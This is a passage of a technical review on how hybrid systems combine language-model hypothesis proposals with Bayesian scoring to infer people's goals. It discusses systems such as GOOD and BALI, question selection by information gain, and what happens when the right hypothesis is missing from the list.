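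This is close to textbook Bayesian inference, because an explicit planner supplies a likelihood that anyone can check. But it depends on the goal being a word to spell, which a program can turn directly into an arrangement of blocks. A goal such as "leave the unfinished puzzle" has no such ready-made translation.

Gelpí and colleagues use a language model in place of the planner. The model writes 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences. For each hypothesis, in a separate request, it reasons from the person's point of view about what they would do next and assigns a probability to every possible move. The system rescales these probabilities to add up to one, observes the actual move and applies Bayes' rule. The update is exact, but the likelihoods are the language model's estimates, and applying Bayes' rule doesn't test whether they are accurate.

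The researchers ran ten versions of the restaurant walk with seven language models and compared the results with an exact calculation. The calculation assumes that the person makes a random move 1% of the time and believes each restaurant has a 95% chance of being open. Every system received the same hypotheses, so the test measured only their scoring. The hybrid's probabilities correlated with the exact ones for all seven models, with a correlation of 0.94 for GPT-4o. When models had to give a posterior directly, with or without step-by-step reasoning, their probabilities did not correlate significantly with the exact ones.

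In another variant, the language model received the same priors and likelihoods but did the final calculation itself. This made no difference for GPT-4o, but some smaller models, such as Gemma 2, did clearly worse. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so they probably don't need a separate scorer for the arithmetic. Asking a separate question about each hypothesis seems more useful.

The method is weaker when a person has a false belief about the world. Gelpí and colleagues also tested it on 300 scenarios in which someone looks for objects in an apartment. It inferred the goal correctly in 67.5% of all the scenarios, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. But when the person had a false belief, it was right 46.6% of the time, slightly better than GPT-4's 42.7% and far below people's 76.7%.

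In the restaurant test, the possible moves were known in advance, but usually a system has to guess what else a person might have done. In a more open test, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's surprise party and has to work out what Alice likes from four occasions when Alice chose food. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes and, for each occasion, six things she might do. Another language model played Alice, so her actions could differ from all six.

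The system dealt with this by measuring how similar the description of Alice's action was to each of the six guesses. It then used the softmax function to turn the similarities into weights proportional to exp(similarity). These similarities can't exceed 1, so the weights stay close together. If one guess matched the action perfectly and the other five had a similarity of 0.3, the perfect match would get only 29% of the weight, and the rest would go to actions Alice didn't take. Bayes' rule has no such step, and the formula as printed loses much of the evidence.

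The result was still better than asking GPT-4o directly. Alice's real tastes included Thai and Indian food, but on three of the four occasions she couldn't follow them, for example because she was ill or had few options. The hybrid gave the two hypotheses that matched her tastes a total probability of 37.1%, while GPT-4o alone gave them 4.7% and put 62.2% on hypotheses about plain or comfort food. This is a single story, but it shows how a likelihood that accounts for a person's circumstances can give less weight to choices those circumstances forced.

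Mangalindan and colleagues use a similar method on a real robot, with a fixed set of goals. A person and the robot build a structure out of coloured pieces, and each has a private picture of how it should look from their own side. For every picture the person might have, a language model predicts the person's moves. In a second request, the model compares these predictions with the person's actual moves, and the result replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule. In a pilot study with five participants, teams needed fewer steps with this method than when the robot made no such inference or used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Participants also trusted the robot more. Five people are too few to tell how large the advantage is.

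This design could make the robot overconfident by counting the same moves more than once. Each comparison covers all the person's moves so far, so if the system multiplies the result into a belief that already reflects the earlier moves, it counts those moves again at every turn. In the table example, the plate would count three times, the newspaper twice and the wiping once, which would raise C from 60% to 75% without any new evidence.

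### Scoring what people say

A planner can't calculate how probable a sentence is. Ma and colleagues obtain this probability through role-play. Their system, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), talks with a user about a task, such as buying ingredients for a cake, and keeps a list of possible goals in plain English. For each goal g, it prompts a language model to play a person who wants g and reads off the probability π(u, g) that the model gives to the user's actual words u. The likelihood is

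p(u | g) = π(u, g) / sum of π(u, g′) over every goal g′ on the list

If the user says "I'd like something sweet", a model playing someone who wants cocoa should assign these words a higher probability than a model playing someone who wants noodles.

The division makes the likelihood add up to one over the goals, whereas a likelihood should add up to one over everything a person might say given a particular goal. This doesn't affect the result, because the divisor is the same for every goal and cancels in Bayes' rule. Role-play also largely avoids the problem of wording affecting language-model priors. The system compares the probability of the same sentence under different goals, so a goal gains little from being short or commonly phrased.

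The prior gets less attention. In the published pseudocode, the update uses the list of goals, the latest question and answer, and the transcript, but not the probabilities from earlier turns. Taken literally, this update scores only the latest reply. Suppose a user says "no dairy" and then answers "yes, please" to a question about the size of the cake. The second reply gives almost no evidence about which goal is right, and the first no longer counts directly toward the scores.

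The language model also proposes the goals. The list begins with a single entry, "Unspecified", for which the model simulates a person with no stated goal. Whenever this entry explains the user's words better than every other entry, the system prompts the model for new goals. The system also removes goals that the model labels irrelevant or that have been the least likely for several rounds.

A later paper on the same system has a different scorer. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), Ma, Qu and colleagues show a language model two candidate sets of goals and ask which is more likely, given the conversation. A clear win earns two points, and a clear loss costs two. If both sets seem likely, each gets a win, and if both seem unlikely, each gets a loss. With W points for wins and L for losses, a set's score is

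(W + 1) / (W + L + 2)

This is the mean of a *beta distribution*, the standard Bayesian model for an unknown success rate. By default, the system acts on a set if its score is at least 0.85 and the distribution is narrow enough. Three clear wins in a row are enough, since they give a score of 7/8. After one clear loss, a set needs eight clear wins.

An intent's win rate differs from the probability that the user has that intent. Suppose a language model compares our three intents when their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, and always picks the more probable one. A wins twice and scores 0.83, B wins once and scores 0.50, and C never wins and scores 0.17. These scores add up to 1.5, not 1. They would be the same if A had a probability of 98%, because a win counts the same however large the difference is. Repeating the comparisons would narrow the distributions even though the user had said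 nothing new. Only the estimate of the win rate is Bayesian, and Ma and colleagues make "no claims of optimality or convergence" for the method.

The later version does allow goals to change. A user may start with "buy cake ingredients", then ask for "vanilla cake for 12", and then add "no dairy". The system can add each goal as it comes up and drop it once the shopping basket satisfies it.

Pairwise comparison also did very well in a small test of ranking. Ma and colleagues took 30 multiple-choice questions with five answers each and had each answer reworded in four ways, which gave 20 candidates per question. Pairwise comparison chose a wording of the right answer every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability for each, was right 56–63% of the time. In a second version, a language model generated ten candidates from the question alone, so the right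 answer might not be among them. Pairwise comparison then lost its advantage, getting 33.3% right while the other methods got between 27% and 37%.

Models outside these hybrid systems also have more trouble writing a person's goal than picking it from a list. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded 348 people acting out everyday situations while wearing camera glasses. A model had to infer what the wearer wanted from an assistant, such as looking up whether an item can be recycled. Choosing from four listed goals, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to write the goal themselves, it was relevant only 55% of the time. A language model graded the written goals, so the 55% isn't strictly comparable with the 84%, and newer models may do better at both tasks.

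GOOD's results on whole tasks are harder to interpret. Language models both played the users in shopping, household and coding tasks and graded the results. In every area, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat systems that used the full conversation or a summary of it. But GOOD had seven configurations, and the best of seven could easily match or beat the other systems by luck.

### Combining speech and action

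*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes BALI, a system for a kitchen robot that can both listen to people and watch them. A person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and then fetch oats and fruit. A language model summarises what has happened so far in one sentence and lists plausible goals, such as fruit oatmeal or a fruit parfait. As the cooking goes on, it adds goals that the evidence supports and drops others.

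BALI also uses a language model to rate how well each goal fits the person's actions and stated preferences, then treats these ratings as probabilities. This part of BALI isn't Bayesian because it has no separate prior or likelihood. As a result, it is impossible to tell whether a goal got a high rating because it is common or because the evidence supports it.

BALI chooses an action by having the judge rate how strongly each goal or preference calls for each possible action. Oatmeal calls for boiling water, and a preference for healthy food calls for fruit. The robot adds up these ratings, looks a few steps ahead and takes the first step of the best sequence. It can often help before the exact goal is clear, for example by fetching fruit, which is useful for both breakfasts.

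Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking trials. In each one, a simulated person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and then cooked one of 30 recipes. The robot had the list of recipes in the closed condition but had to come up with the goals itself in the open condition. The comparison used the role-play version of GOOD. Accuracy is the share of time steps at which the robot's guess was right, and extra steps are steps the recipe didn't need.

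| | Top guess right | Right goal in top three | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open goals** | | | |
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |
| **Known goals** | | | |
| BALI, no questions | 62.5% | 88.9% | 1.9 |
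| BALI with questions | 64.0% | 90.3% | 1.6 |
| BALI with known methods, no questions | 68.4% | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| BALI with known methods and questions | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0 |

When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was right hardly more often than GOOD's or even the small language model's. Its advantages were that the right goal was nearly always among its top three guesses and that the robot took far fewer useless actions. Asking about two questions per trial made its top guess right much more often.

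In the last two rows, Ghose and colleagues gave the system many ways of preparing each recipe and trained an ordinary classifier on 300,000 action sequences to recognise the recipe from the steps so far. They replaced the judge's ratings with how often each action occurred in the known methods. When the system could also ask questions, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 95.0%. The system did best when it had real data on what people with each goal do, which is the information a likelihood should contain. Such data exist only for goals listed beforehand.

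Some of these figures are puzzling. With questions, the small model did better with open goals (75.2%) than with the full list of recipes (64.0%), possibly because it is easier to count a loosely worded goal as correct than to pick one recipe from several similar ones. The timing doesn't fit these figures either. With open goals and questions, the last wrong guess reportedly came 6–7% of the way through a trial on average, which would mean the robot was right at least 93% of the time.

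The simulated people also never made mistakes or changed their goals, so the trials didn't test the difficulties described at the start of this section. And familiar recipes are among the goals a language model is most likely to propose.

Three trials with a real robot arm are too few for statistics, but they show how such a system can go wrong. One participant asked for "something quick" and started making a smoothie, and the robot began blending before all the ingredients were there. Another asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that could have gone into several dishes. The robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl, and inferred from the answer, "the bowl", that they were making a salad. Its one mistake was pouring oil into the bowl. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds of computation.

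### Choosing which question to ask

A good question is one whose answer will probably change the posterior a lot. To measure this, we first need a measure of uncertainty. The *entropy* of a posterior is

H = − sum of p(h) × log₂ p(h) over every hypothesis h

It is 0 when one hypothesis has all the probability and 1 bit when two hypotheses have 50% each. The *expected information gain* of a question x is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

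EIG(x) = H(now) − sum of p(y | x) × H(after answer y) over every possible answer y

Before the person answers question x, the posterior gives a probability for each possible answer. The probability of answer y is the sum of p(h) × p(y | x, h) over every hypothesis h, where p(h) is the posterior probability of h and p(y | x, h) is the probability that a person with goal h would give that answer.

Suppose the robot has heard "Clear the table" and assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to A, B and C. The entropy of this distribution is 1.30 bits. The table below compares three yes-or-no questions, assuming the person answers truthfully.

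| Question | "Yes" means | Information gain in bits | Gain if both answers counted as equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the puzzle stay? | A or C | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Only the dishes? | A | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Everything except the puzzle? | C | 0.47 | 0.84 |

"Only the dishes?" has the highest expected information gain because its answer is the hardest to predict. A yes shows what the person wants, but a no leaves a 75% probability for B and 25% for C, so a robot that acted on its best guess would break up the puzzle whenever the person wanted C. Asking "Should the puzzle stay?" gives less information but prevents that mistake. At worst, the robot would leave some clutter behind. Expected information gain doesn't reflect this difference because it weighs all uncertainty equally, even about things that hardly matter.

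The last column shows the effect of a shortcut in BALI. BALI does use Bayes' rule for its questions, with the judge's ratings of how well each answer fits each goal as the likelihood. But Ghose and colleagues assume for simplicity that all answers are equally likely. This exaggerates the value of asking about unlikely goals, since the robot expects a yes 50% of the time when it should expect one only 10% of the time. In this example, the assumption also changes which question comes first, and the new first question protects the puzzle only by accident.

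BALI has a separate rule for whether to ask at all. An interruption has a cost, which is highest just after the last question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when

H > cost × log(number of goals)

The logarithm of the number of goals is the highest possible entropy, so the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of that maximum, exceeds the cost. If three goals have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the share is 82%. Ghose and colleagues describe the rule as weighing the expected information gain against the cost of interrupting, but the formula uses the total uncertainty instead. A robot could therefore be uncertain enough to ask even though none of its questions would help.

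The block game Zendo is a cleaner test of choosing by information gain. Each arrangement a player builds is an experiment, which serves the same purpose as a question. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* defines an experiment's value as the average change in the posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This equals the value given by the formula above. The system can calculate it only over the hypotheses it currently holds.

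The researchers kept the way of updating hypotheses the same and changed only the way of choosing experiments:

| How the system chooses experiments | Hard rules, score out of 8 | Fuzzy rules, score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The language model chooses | 4.72 | 4.52 |
| At random | 5.84 | 5.03 |
| Highest expected information gain | 6.55 | 5.35 |

A player who guesses scores 4, so the experiments were of little use when the language model chose them. Random arrangements were much better. The highest score came when the language model suggested ten experiments, some to support and some to refute each current hypothesis, and the system calculated which was the most informative.

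The language model's suggestions were unnecessary, because random ones worked about as well. When a simple hand-written program generated ten random arrangements, choosing the most informative one also gave a score of 6.55. With five candidates, the scores were 6.23 for random arrangements and 6.19 for the model's. With only one candidate, and so no choice to make, they were 5.84 and 5.73. The model's low score of 4.72 therefore seems to come from how it picked an experiment when asked for a good one. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and a current model that reasons before answering might well choose better.

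This result probably doesn't fully carry over to conversations. It is easy to write a program that puts blocks together at random, because a scene has only a few attributes. A program that put words together at random would hardly ever produce a question, so a robot still needs a language model to suggest what to ask. Calculating which suggestion is best should still be valuable.

The shopping assistant mentioned earlier is a first test of this. A language model suggests questions, and the system computes an exact posterior over a fixed list of products and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared it with plain prompting and with ReAct, a method in which a language model reasons before each action. Their system asked more informative questions and found the customer's preferred product more often. The second result is more convincing,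 because the system is designed to choose informative questions.

With a fixed list of products, the assistant can work out in advance what every answer would mean. When the goals are open-ended, a question's calculated value depends on which goals the proposer has written. Suppose a robot's list contains only goals A and B, and it predicts the same reply to "Is there anything else I should know?" under both. The question then has an expected information gain of zero, even though it is the one most likely to reveal a goal missing from the list.

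## Whether open proposals escape misspecification

A robot can fail to work out what someone wants in three ways. It may have no way to express the right goal, the proposer may never write that goal even though it can be expressed, or the proposer may write it and the scorer rank it too low. These failures need different remedies, but someone watching the robot do the wrong thing couldn't tell which had happened. The table shows how each could make the robot miss intent C, which is to leave the puzzle where it is.

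| Failure | How the robot loses C | Do more samples help? | Does more evidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to express it | The camera software reports only "various objects", so the system can't connect a sentence about a puzzle to the scene | No | No |
| Never proposed | The proposer writes A and B in many wordings | Yes, unless C is extremely rare | Only if it prompts the proposer to write C |
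| Scored wrongly | The scorer underestimates how often people who want C say "Clear the table" | No | Usually, if the scorer reads the new evidence correctly |

Replacing a fixed list of hypotheses with a language model mainly helps with goals that the system couldn't otherwise express, and there is good evidence that it helps with those.

### Concepts that a hand-written language leaves out

The program learner in Ellis's shape experiments could not express the majority colour or the least common colour. The hybrid learned both concepts almost as fast as people. It needed two batches of shapes to learn the majority colour, the same as people, and four to learn the least common colour, one more than people. Ellis had not prepared the hybrid for these concepts, and its prior still came from people's answers about the original 112 concepts.

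The hybrid turns each sentence into a Python program, and Python can express any computation. On paper, then, its hypothesis space has no gaps like the ones that defeated its rival. Ellis points out that one can describe the system as Bayesian program learning with an unusual prior:

p(program) = sum of p(sentence) × p(program | sentence) over every sentence

The English sentences determine which programs the system tries, so in practice it can consider only the hypotheses that the language model writes.

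*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* reports a similar test with the block game Zendo. Other researchers had designed a formal language specifically for Zendo rules, but it can't express "the majority of blocks is red". The new study collected human data on this rule, and both people and the hybrid learned it 30–40% of the time, so both could evidently represent it. The success rate doesn't show why the hybrid usually failed. It may never have written the rule, or it may have chosen experiments that couldn't separate the rule from a simpler one, such as "there are at least two red blocks".

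The same study compared how well several models predicted people's individual answers in Zendo, measured by the total log probability of the answers, where a number closer to zero is better. The hybrid with fuzzy rules, updating after each experiment, scored −1,479. The best earlier model, which used the formal language, scored −1,539, even though it was fitted to human data and the hybrid was not. English alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the hybrid did worse than the earlier model when it processed all the evidence at once (−1,661) and far worse when it scored rules as having no exceptions (−5,210).

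A system that states its hypotheses in English is still limited in what it can express. Ellis considers only abstract concepts, such as "prime numbers less than 30", and leaves out those that depend on perception or movement, such as "dog" or "chewing". A wish like "make the table look the way it usually does" is closer to the second kind.

The Zendo researchers also acknowledge that their system never conjectures unseen objects, as people often do. For example, a language model can easily propose that the puzzle should stay because the person's daughter is coming back to finish it, but a scorer given only the objects on the table has no data to check that hypothesis against.

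### How many samples a rare hypothesis needs

In the earlier table example, leaving out C raises A's probability from 33% to 82%, so the robot looks confident without good reason.

If each sample has a chance q of being C, independently of the others, the coverage after N samples is

coverage = 1 − (1 − q)^N

For 95% coverage, N has to be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q), which is about 3 / q when q is small.

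| Chance that one sample is C | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | about 3 million |
| 0 | 100% | no number is enough |

Ellis asks only that the proposer be right often enough "to not need many millions of proposals", but drew about 100. For 100 proposals to have a 95% chance of including the right hypothesis, each must have a probability q of about 3% of being right. With ten proposals and no revision, q must be 26%.

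Repeated sampling therefore solves the problem of rare proposals but does nothing about absent ones. In practice, a proposal with a q of one in a trillion is as good as absent, even though a language model that samples from all possible words gives every sentence some probability. At a temperature of zero, which the Zendo system used for its revisions, asking again adds nothing.

Averages can hide this difference. Suppose the proposer writes C in 2% of samples, averaged over many households where C is the right answer. The rate might be 2% in every household, or 4% in half of them and zero in the rest. With 100 samples per household, coverage is 87% in the first case and 49% in the second, and no amount of sampling could raise the second figure above 50%. GPT-4's results on the ARC grid puzzles looked more like the uneven case. For household goals, the proposer will presumably do worst where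 people's habits differ most from those in its training data.

Detailed goals are also harder to propose. Suppose the right intent has five details, such as leaving the puzzle and rinsing the glasses before stacking them, and the proposer has an independent 20% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all five in one sentence is 0.2^5, or 0.032%, so a 95% chance of proposing the full intent at least once would take about 9,400 samples. If the system can add one detail at a time, 14 samples per detail give a 95% chance of finding it. But this only works if a partly correct hypothesis scores well enough to be kept until the next revision. Ellis is unsure whether the method can scale to complex systems of rules and considers iterative revision promising. The Zendo researchers used iterative revision and still describe many of their system's hypotheses as "simple and stereotyped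 in form".

### What more evidence does when the truth is missing

One might hope that enough evidence would eventually correct the robot anyway. A theorem in statistics describes what happens instead. Robert Berk proved an early version in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended this line of work to very large sets of hypotheses and calculated how quickly the posterior settles. When the truth is missing, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to it. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, and the winner is the hypothesis h that minimises

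KL(h) = sum of P₀(x) × ln(P₀(x) / p(x | h)) over every possible observation x

Here P₀(x) is the true probability of observation x. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis assigns every observation its true probability, and large if it assigns very low probability to observations that occur often.

Suppose the person wants C every evening, but the robot's list contains only A and B. After each dinner, the robot notes what she left on the table.

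| Result | How often it really happens | Probability under A (dishes only) | Probability under B (everything) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dishes are gone | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Everything is gone | 5% | 2% | 80% |
| Only the puzzle is left | 85% | 8% | 15% |

Both hypotheses predict badly. B's divergence is lower, at 1.41 compared with 1.83 for A, mainly because B gives the most common result a probability of 15% and A gives it 8%. Over 20 typical evenings, the person leaves only the puzzle 17 times, takes only the dishes twice and clears everything once. This record is about 5,400 times more likely under B than under A. Even if A was twice as probable as B at the start, B ends up with a probability of 99.96%. The robot is then practically certain that she wants the puzzle gone, although she left it in place on 19 of the 20 evenings.

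The extra evidence made the robot's behaviour worse, because A would only have left some clutter behind. The theorem concerns closeness in prediction, and the hypothesis that is closest in prediction can be the most harmful to act on. A wrong assumption can also leave the part of the answer that matters unaffected. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, a statistician fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, but under suitable conditions the method still finds the right curve.

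The theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the prior give enough probability to hypotheses near the best one. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that the usual assumption about the prior isn't sufficient when the truth is not among the hypotheses. They also discuss a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but come from different distributions. A household would need that extension because different dinners leave different things on the table. The technical conditions on the prior matter little for a robot with two or three sentences on its list.

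A more important condition is that the set of hypotheses and the prior stay fixed. A hybrid system violates this condition whenever its proposer reads new evidence and writes new candidates. The theorem still applies while the list is unchanged, so the robot will drift towards B until the proposer adds C. But the theorem doesn't imply that the robot must stay at B.

If the proposer writes C after the 20th evening, and the system scores it against all 20 results, C's likelihood is more than a trillion times B's. C would then be more probable than B even with a prior of one in a million. Ellis's shape system works this way, adding new proposals in every round and scoring all of them against all the examples so far, although it gives older examples less weight. Open-ended proposals can therefore make misspecification temporary, while a robot with a fixed list would assign more and more probability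 to B.

How long the error lasts depends on q. If the robot draws 100 new candidates every evening and each has a 0.01% chance of being C, C will take about 100 evenings to appear on average. Evidence could shorten the wait, because the proposer also receives it as input. After 19 evenings with an untouched puzzle, even a weak language model would probably mention the puzzle if the scene description included it. If the prompt also lists the current leading candidates and asks for small changes to them, the new candidates may remain variations on A and B.

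### When one model proposes, translates and judges

Even if C reaches the scorer, the scorer may have the same blind spot as the proposer. Some systems use different language models for different steps. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules*, for example, used GPT-4 Turbo to propose rules and GPT-3.5 to translate them into code. But Zhang and colleagues and Gelpí and colleagues each used a single model for both the hypotheses and their likelihoods.

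Using one model both to propose and to score interpretations matters because the scorer is supposed to catch the proposer's mistakes. Suppose the proposer's top-ranked interpretation is wrong in 20% of households, and the scorer would accept a wrong interpretation in 20% of households. A wrong interpretation gets past both in 4% of households if these errors are independent, but in 20% if they occur in the same households, because the scorer then rejects none of the proposer's wrong interpretations.

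In the table example, a model might take "clear" to mean that nothing should remain. It would then seldom propose C, and it would underestimate how often someone who wants C says only "Clear the table", perhaps putting it at 1% instead of 10%. That lower estimate alone reduces C's posterior after the plate, the newspaper and the wiping from 60% to 13% and raises A's to 71%, so adding C to the list by hand would not be enough to save the puzzle.

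More evidence could still put C ahead, because C gains on A by a factor of 2.5 each time the person wipes round the puzzle and would overtake it after two more such observations. But this assumes that the scorer scores the wiping correctly. If the same model scores it as careless cleaning by someone who wants everything gone, the new evidence will also count for too little.

Scoring hypotheses by running code removes much of this problem. Once a model has translated "powers of two" into a correct program, the program accepts 16 and rejects 24, no matter how implausible the model rates the rule. A shared misunderstanding can then affect the likelihood only by making the translation wrong. Running code does not help when the hypotheses are intents, because no program can calculate how likely a person is to say something.

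In the false-belief tests by Gelpí and colleagues, the hybrid did only slightly better than GPT-4 alone, perhaps because the model that misreads such scenes also supplies the likelihoods. Using a second model from another developer might help, but the two may well share some assumptions if they learned from much the same text. Zhang and colleagues used a single model throughout, so their results can't show how much a second one would add.

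Agreement among the surviving hypotheses isn't good evidence that the list is complete. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty by counting the test cases on which their ten hypotheses disagree. On the digit-sum task, the Metropolis-Hastings version's hypotheses disagreed on 29, 30 and 3 of 60 cases in its three runs, correctly reflecting a mix of right and wrong rules. The sequential Monte Carlo version's hypotheses never disagreed on the three tasks where it scored 100%. But that version replaces poor hypotheses with copies of good ones, which makes agreement more likely whether or not the surviving rule is right.

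### How people cope without a list

People have the same difficulty. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) reviews studies in which people's judgments come close to Bayes' rule when the experimenter supplies the hypotheses. When people have to think of hypotheses themselves, they consider only some of the possible ones, and their judgments become biased.

Dasgupta and colleagues open with the example of Johannes Kepler, who started from the common belief that planets move in circles and struggled for years to make it fit. They argue that he failed to generate the right hypothesis, rather than simply preferring circles to ellipses, because he tried several other shapes before he thought of an ellipse. According to their footnote, however, Kepler had earlier tried an oval and rejected it, and realised only seven years later that it was equivalent to his ellipse.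 If so, he had already proposed something very close to the truth and scored it wrongly. Even with a written record of someone's reasoning, it can be hard to tell whether they never thought of a hypothesis or misjudged it.

Dasgupta and colleagues explain the biases with a version of Metropolis-Hastings. In their model, a person moves from one hypothesis to a similar one and stops after a few steps, so the starting point strongly influences their judgment. The wording of a question can supply that starting point. People judge a broad hypothesis more probable if its description lists typical examples, and less probable if it lists unusual ones. "She wants something left on the table" might seem more likely if we add "such as the flowers or a candle". The model reproduces both effects, and the researchers' experiments confirmed that either one could be produced in the same task. They only partly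 confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load.

With unlimited samples, this model would reach the correct posterior, so it implies that the hypotheses people miss are rare ones that more thinking would find. The hybrid systems give some support to the idea that people consider few hypotheses. Ellis's system needed 50 to 100 proposals to match the average answers of eight people, and Ellis suggests that each person may need only a couple of dozen. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* found that in Zendo, more calls to the language model made the system first more like people and then less. A robot has no reason to stop where people do, but the sampling model gives no estimate of how many hypotheses a proposer can never reach.

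People also fail to notice what someone else has left out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams of why a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the ignition system, the fuel system and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. One group of mechanics estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with three of the main branches missing. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have been higher by the total for the missing branches, but it was higher by only about half that amount. The missing branches misled people who weren't mechanics even more.

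This weakens one of the main arguments for explicit hypotheses, that a person can read the list and object to it. Reading the list should help people spot a bad candidate, but they may not notice that a candidate is missing, and the mechanics' expertise only partly protected them from this oversight. The speaker is better placed because she knows what she wants, but a designer who checks the system's lists in advance is in much the same position as the mechanics.

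Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the kind of error the mechanics made. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the diagram to be complete. The last explanation would be a particular problem for a robot, because people tend to trust a polished list with precise percentages.

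Lists written by people can be incomplete too. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* cites an experiment by Gettys and colleagues in which individual students came up with only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem. A designer's own list of goals could easily have similar gaps, so a language model could improve on it without covering every goal.

Priors fitted to human answers may also reflect how easily people think of a hypothesis, not just how plausible they find it. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2010) describe this problem for Bayesian models of people in *Deconfounding Hypothesis Generation and Evaluation in Bayesian Models*. If hardly anyone's answers fit C, people may consider C unlikely, or it may not have occurred to them. Ellis's fitting method uses only the answers, so it could give C a low prior in both cases. In the second case, the scorer would penalise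 C for being hard to think of, even though the proposer had already proposed it.

### Whether existing tests could find a blind spot

A test can reveal a proposer's blind spots only if some of the right answers lie in them. A language model must have read many times about most of the hidden rules in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues used seven small artificial tasks. Three required the system to find a formula (3x + 4, 3x² + x + 2 or sin(x) + 2), two to separate groups of points, and two to discover whether a sequence of four numbers had an even digit sum or contained a zero. The researchers list the tasks' small scale and artificial nature among the study's limitations.

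In one task, where the two groups of points form circles, the system's starting prompt also included the hint "The decision boundary is a circle". Zhang and colleagues included it to make a fair comparison with an earlier study that had done the same. Both versions of their system scored 100%, but this result can't show that the model would have thought of a circle without the hint. It only had to find the circle's position and size. That could still fail, since one of five runs of the older method on the same data reached only 67.5% with the same hint.

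Ellis's two colour concepts and the Zendo majority rule are better tests, because they show that a hybrid can learn something that rival models couldn't express. But the researchers chose them to expose the limits of formal languages. All three are short, ordinary English phrases, so one would expect a language model to do well on them. A corresponding test of the proposer's limits would use rules that formal languages express easily but language models seldom write.

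One of the original shape concepts comes close to this. The true rule was "the largest shape, if it also happens to be blue", but Ellis's system, and apparently people too, mistook it for "the largest blue shape". The two rules differ when the largest shape isn't blue but a smaller one is. The true rule then selects nothing, while the simpler one selects the largest blue shape. A scorer that considers both rules should come to prefer the true one after a few such batches, unless the prior is strongly against it. The system probably either never proposed the true rule or gave it a very low prior. Ellis counts the shared mistake as a success, which is reasonable in a model of human learning, but a familiar idea still displaced a slightly odd one that was true.

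The goal-inference experiments have mostly used recipes, restaurants and everyday errands, and language models or simple programs simulated many of the users. A simulated user is unlikely to have a goal that a similar language model would never propose. The false-belief scenes put people in less straightforward situations, but the goals were still ordinary objects in an apartment. In their test with bird photographs, Feng and colleagues deliberately withheld useful information from the proposer, which made good proposals rarer but did not make the right answers unusual.

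Accuracy can depend heavily on whether the right answer is supplied. In the ranking test by Ma and colleagues, the best method's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when a language model had to generate the candidates itself. Reporting only final accuracy would hide this difference, so it would be more useful to report how often the right hypothesis was on the list and, separately, how often the scorer ranked it first when it was there.

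For household instructions, one could show the same scene to many people with different habits, ask each what they would mean by "Clear the table", and count how many of their answers the proposer writes in 100 attempts. This would measure coverage directly, including for people whose wishes are uncommon. The hard part would be deciding what counts as a match. A lenient judge might accept "tidy up sensibly" as a match for "leave the puzzle", and so credit the proposer with a hypothesis that gives the robot no reason to leave the puzzle where it is.

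## Detecting and repairing a missing hypothesis

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example in which one hypothesis becomes nearly certain even though all the hypotheses considered fit the data badly. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She expects to find it in 1% of dishes if the kitchen follows the hygiene rules and in 20% if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. If both hypotheses start out equally probable, she ends up 99.99997% sure that the kitchen breaks the rules. Yet even a kitchen that breaks the rules would produce five bad dishes only about once in 3,000 visits. She then realizes that the test strips might be contaminated. Contaminated strips would turn positive every time, so with equal priors this explanation is 3,125 times as probable as the kitchen breaking the rules.

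Her posterior contained no hint of this, because a posterior only compares hypotheses with one another. It would have been the same if both likelihoods had been a million times smaller. The hint is in the number that Bayes' rule divides by, the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses on the list, which was 0.00016 here. A system has to calculate this number anyway, so checking it takes almost no extra computation.

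### Checking predictions against new actions

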